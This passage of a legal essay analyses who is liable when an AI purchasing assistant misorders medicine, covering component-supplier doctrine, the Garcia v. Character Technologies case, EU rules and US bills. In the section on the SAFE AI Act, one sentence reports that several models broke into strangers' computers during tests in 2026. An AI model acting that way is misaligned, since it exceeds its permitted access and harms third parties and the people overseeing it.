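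Many states follow section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. A component's supplier is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Otherwise, the supplier is not liable for what someone else builds with the component. If it were, a firm that sells chain by the meter would need to study every machine its customers make.

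Whether the model was defective by itself depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. The patient has unusual evidence of such a design, because the developer was running the old version shortly before the update, and that version read the unit correctly. The developer would answer that the new version was better overall and misread the unit only because of instructions the integrator had written for the old one. If tests show that the new version reads the unit correctly with other instructions, the fault lay in the combination of model and instructions, and the developer's liability would depend on its part in the integration.

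Selling access through a standard interface is probably not substantial participation, but writing the assistant's instructions with the integrator, or fine-tuning the model on the hospital's orders, might be. A developer that sends engineers to help with a difficult medical system may therefore take on more liability than one that only sells access. This gives developers a reason not to send engineers, who might catch a mistake. Courts can weaken that incentive by requiring more than ordinary cooperation. In one Florida case, a federal court held that working with the carmaker on the design did not by itself make the designer of a car's seats a substantial participant.

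Both routes depend on the model being a product. Courts have often treated software as a service, and strict product liability (liability without proof of carelessness) does not apply to services. In that case, the patient could still sue for negligence.

A supplier may also have to warn about dangers that arise when its product is combined with another. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), two Navy veterans developed cancer after exposure to asbestos on ships. The defendants had supplied pumps, turbines and blowers without asbestos, and the Navy added the asbestos insulation the equipment needed to work. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires another part, it knows or should know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realize the danger.

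The Court had rejected two simpler rules. One would have required a warning whenever a manufacturer could foresee a dangerous addition, which would have covered far too much. The other would have excused a manufacturer from warning about any part it did not supply. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two others dissented in favor of the second rule because they thought the firm that makes the dangerous part is best placed to warn about it.

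A model works without a purchasing tool, so the developer normally has no such duty when an integrator adds one. It could have one if its guide directed integrators to let the model place orders without human approval, because the Court treated a manufacturer's direction to add a part as one way of requiring it. The developer could still argue that everyone knows models make mistakes. The integrator knows this, but the nurse may not know that a model placed the order. *DeVries* is a maritime law decision, so it would apply more clearly to the claim of a patient on a Navy hospital ship than to that of a patient in Texas, where state law would govern.

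### The claim against Google

The best-known attempt to apply the component rule to a language model is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, who had become attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. She sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. The founders had developed an earlier language model, LaMDA, at Google, but the company refused to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left in 2021 and launched the app about a year later.

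Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025 the judge allowed the claim against Google to proceed on both grounds for holding a component supplier liable. She accepted Garcia's allegations as true, as a court must at that stage. Garcia alleged that the founders had first built the underlying model at Google and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. She also alleged that the app could not have existed without specialized chips supplied by Google's cloud service.

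The judge said that Google would not have supplied a component if the founders had only used technology similar to what Google had made public. That limit should protect a developer that publishes a research paper, but it less clearly protects one that publishes its model's weights, because the integrator then runs the developer's actual model rather than something similar.

The part of the order about chips could worry hosts more, because the judge treated Google's cloud infrastructure as evidence that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. But the alleged relationship was unusually close. Google later rehired the startup's founders and paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included a license to the startup's model. A cloud company that rents the same computers to everyone and has no model of its own in the product has a much better argument against liability.

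The judge also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted the app's maker. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it, and routine business services do not count. Garcia relied on internal Google research about the dangers of its models. The patient in the supply example could make a similar argument if the developer's own tests had revealed the confusion over units. But a developer that cannot see its customers' orders may know that its model has a fault without knowing that an integrator is using it unsafely to order medicine.

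According to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025), the judge considered whether a chatbot is a product and allowed the product claims because the alleged defects in the app's design had made the harmful conversations possible. By that reasoning, a missing check on drug strengths looks like a product defect too. Google told Law360 that it strongly disagreed with the ruling and had not created any component of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

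No jury tested the allegations. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle other families' cases. The earlier order is therefore one trial judge's view of what a plaintiff may try to prove. It is useful to the patient's lawyers, but other courts need not follow it. An ordinary developer is also less involved with an integrator than Google allegedly was with Character.AI.

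### New rules in Europe and bills in Congress

European Union legislation has settled several points that American courts are still working out. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which takes effect through the national laws of the member states, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over a network. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

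If a hospital in the EU bought the same assistant after that date and the same accident happened, the patient could claim against the integrator as manufacturer of the finished product, without proving carelessness. The patient could also claim against the developer if the model was a defective component that made the assistant defective. The developer would have a defense if the defect came from the assistant's design or from the integrator's instructions to the developer. This defense is close to the American component rule.

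The directive is stricter about updates. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defense if the defect came from a software update within its control. The developer therefore could not defend itself by showing that the model read units correctly on the day of sale.

The directive also makes evidence easier to get. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented a plausible claim, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely. Where both firms are liable, the patient can collect the full amount from either, and no contract term can limit what the patient receives. The directive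 covers death, injury and some damage to private property and data, so it would not compensate an agency that had bought $3 million of the wrong parts.

In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would place liability on developers more directly. The discussion draft would make them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the Act's outline in November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a floor that states may exceed.

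Such a rule most naturally applies to a model that breaks into a stranger's computers during a test, as several did in 2026. It applies less clearly to the medicine order. Nobody intended the tenfold dose, the model placed its order with a supplier, and a nurse's mistake came between that order and the injury. A developer would argue that its model took no action "against" the patient. If the rule did apply, the developer might have to pay for an error that began with the integrator's instructions. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment.

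Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Other proposals differ over when an integrator should count as a developer. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered product as a developer, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. An integrator that fine-tuned its model could easily meet that definition. A model state law from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless a third party had substantially altered the model. Under that law, the two firms would have good reason to dispute whether fine-tuning on 100,000 supply orders was a substantial alteration.

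### Dividing the patient's $2 million

Suppose the patient is a soldier's spouse, and a court finds the integrator 40 percent at fault for its instructions and missing check, the developer 40 percent for the update, and the agency 20 percent for the nurse's mistake. In some states, each party pays only its own share. In others, the patient can collect more than one party's share from whichever firm has the money, and that firm must then recover anything beyond its own share from the other firm.

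The liability cap in the developer's contract may then limit what the integrator can recover from the developer, if the cap is worded broadly enough. The contract may also require the integrator to indemnify the developer against claims by outsiders. The table leaves out legal fees and assumes that both firms can pay.

| Circumstances | Integrator pays | Developer pays | Agency pays | Patient bears |
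|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party pays its own share | $800,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 | Nothing |
| The patient collects both firms' shares from the integrator, whose claim against the developer is capped at $400,000 | $1.2 million | $400,000 | $400,000 | Nothing |
| The integrator has agreed to indemnify the developer | $1.6 million | Nothing | $400,000 | Nothing |
| The patient is a serving soldier, and state law makes the two firms cover the agency's share | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing | Nothing |
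| The government contractor defense protects both firms | Nothing | Nothing | $400,000 | $1.6 million |

The law is harsh on the firms when a soldier is injured, because they cannot recover the agency's share from the government. In *Stencel Aero Engineering v. United States* (1977), a pilot was injured when the ejection system in his fighter jet malfunctioned, and he sued the system's maker. The Supreme Court would not let the maker seek indemnity from the government, because the government would then have paid indirectly for an injury the pilot could not sue it over.

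The main objection to the contractor defense, shown in the final row, is that it protects the government's freedom to choose a design but leaves the injured person to bear the loss. Congress could compensate such people directly, as it does in some other settings.

An indemnity clause can make the integrator pay the developer's whole share of the damages, however the court divides the fault. A second model law from the Future of Life Institute would void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer, and would exempt integrators from its strict liability. It targets catastrophic harm, so it probably would not help in a case with one patient. For now the integrator has to negotiate. It could ask the developer to drop the indemnity for claims that arise from the developer's own updates and to exempt bodily injury from the cap. It could also buy insurance that covers injuries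 as well as technology errors. If the developer refuses, the integrator can still keep the assistant from ordering any drug strength that a pharmacist has not approved in advance.
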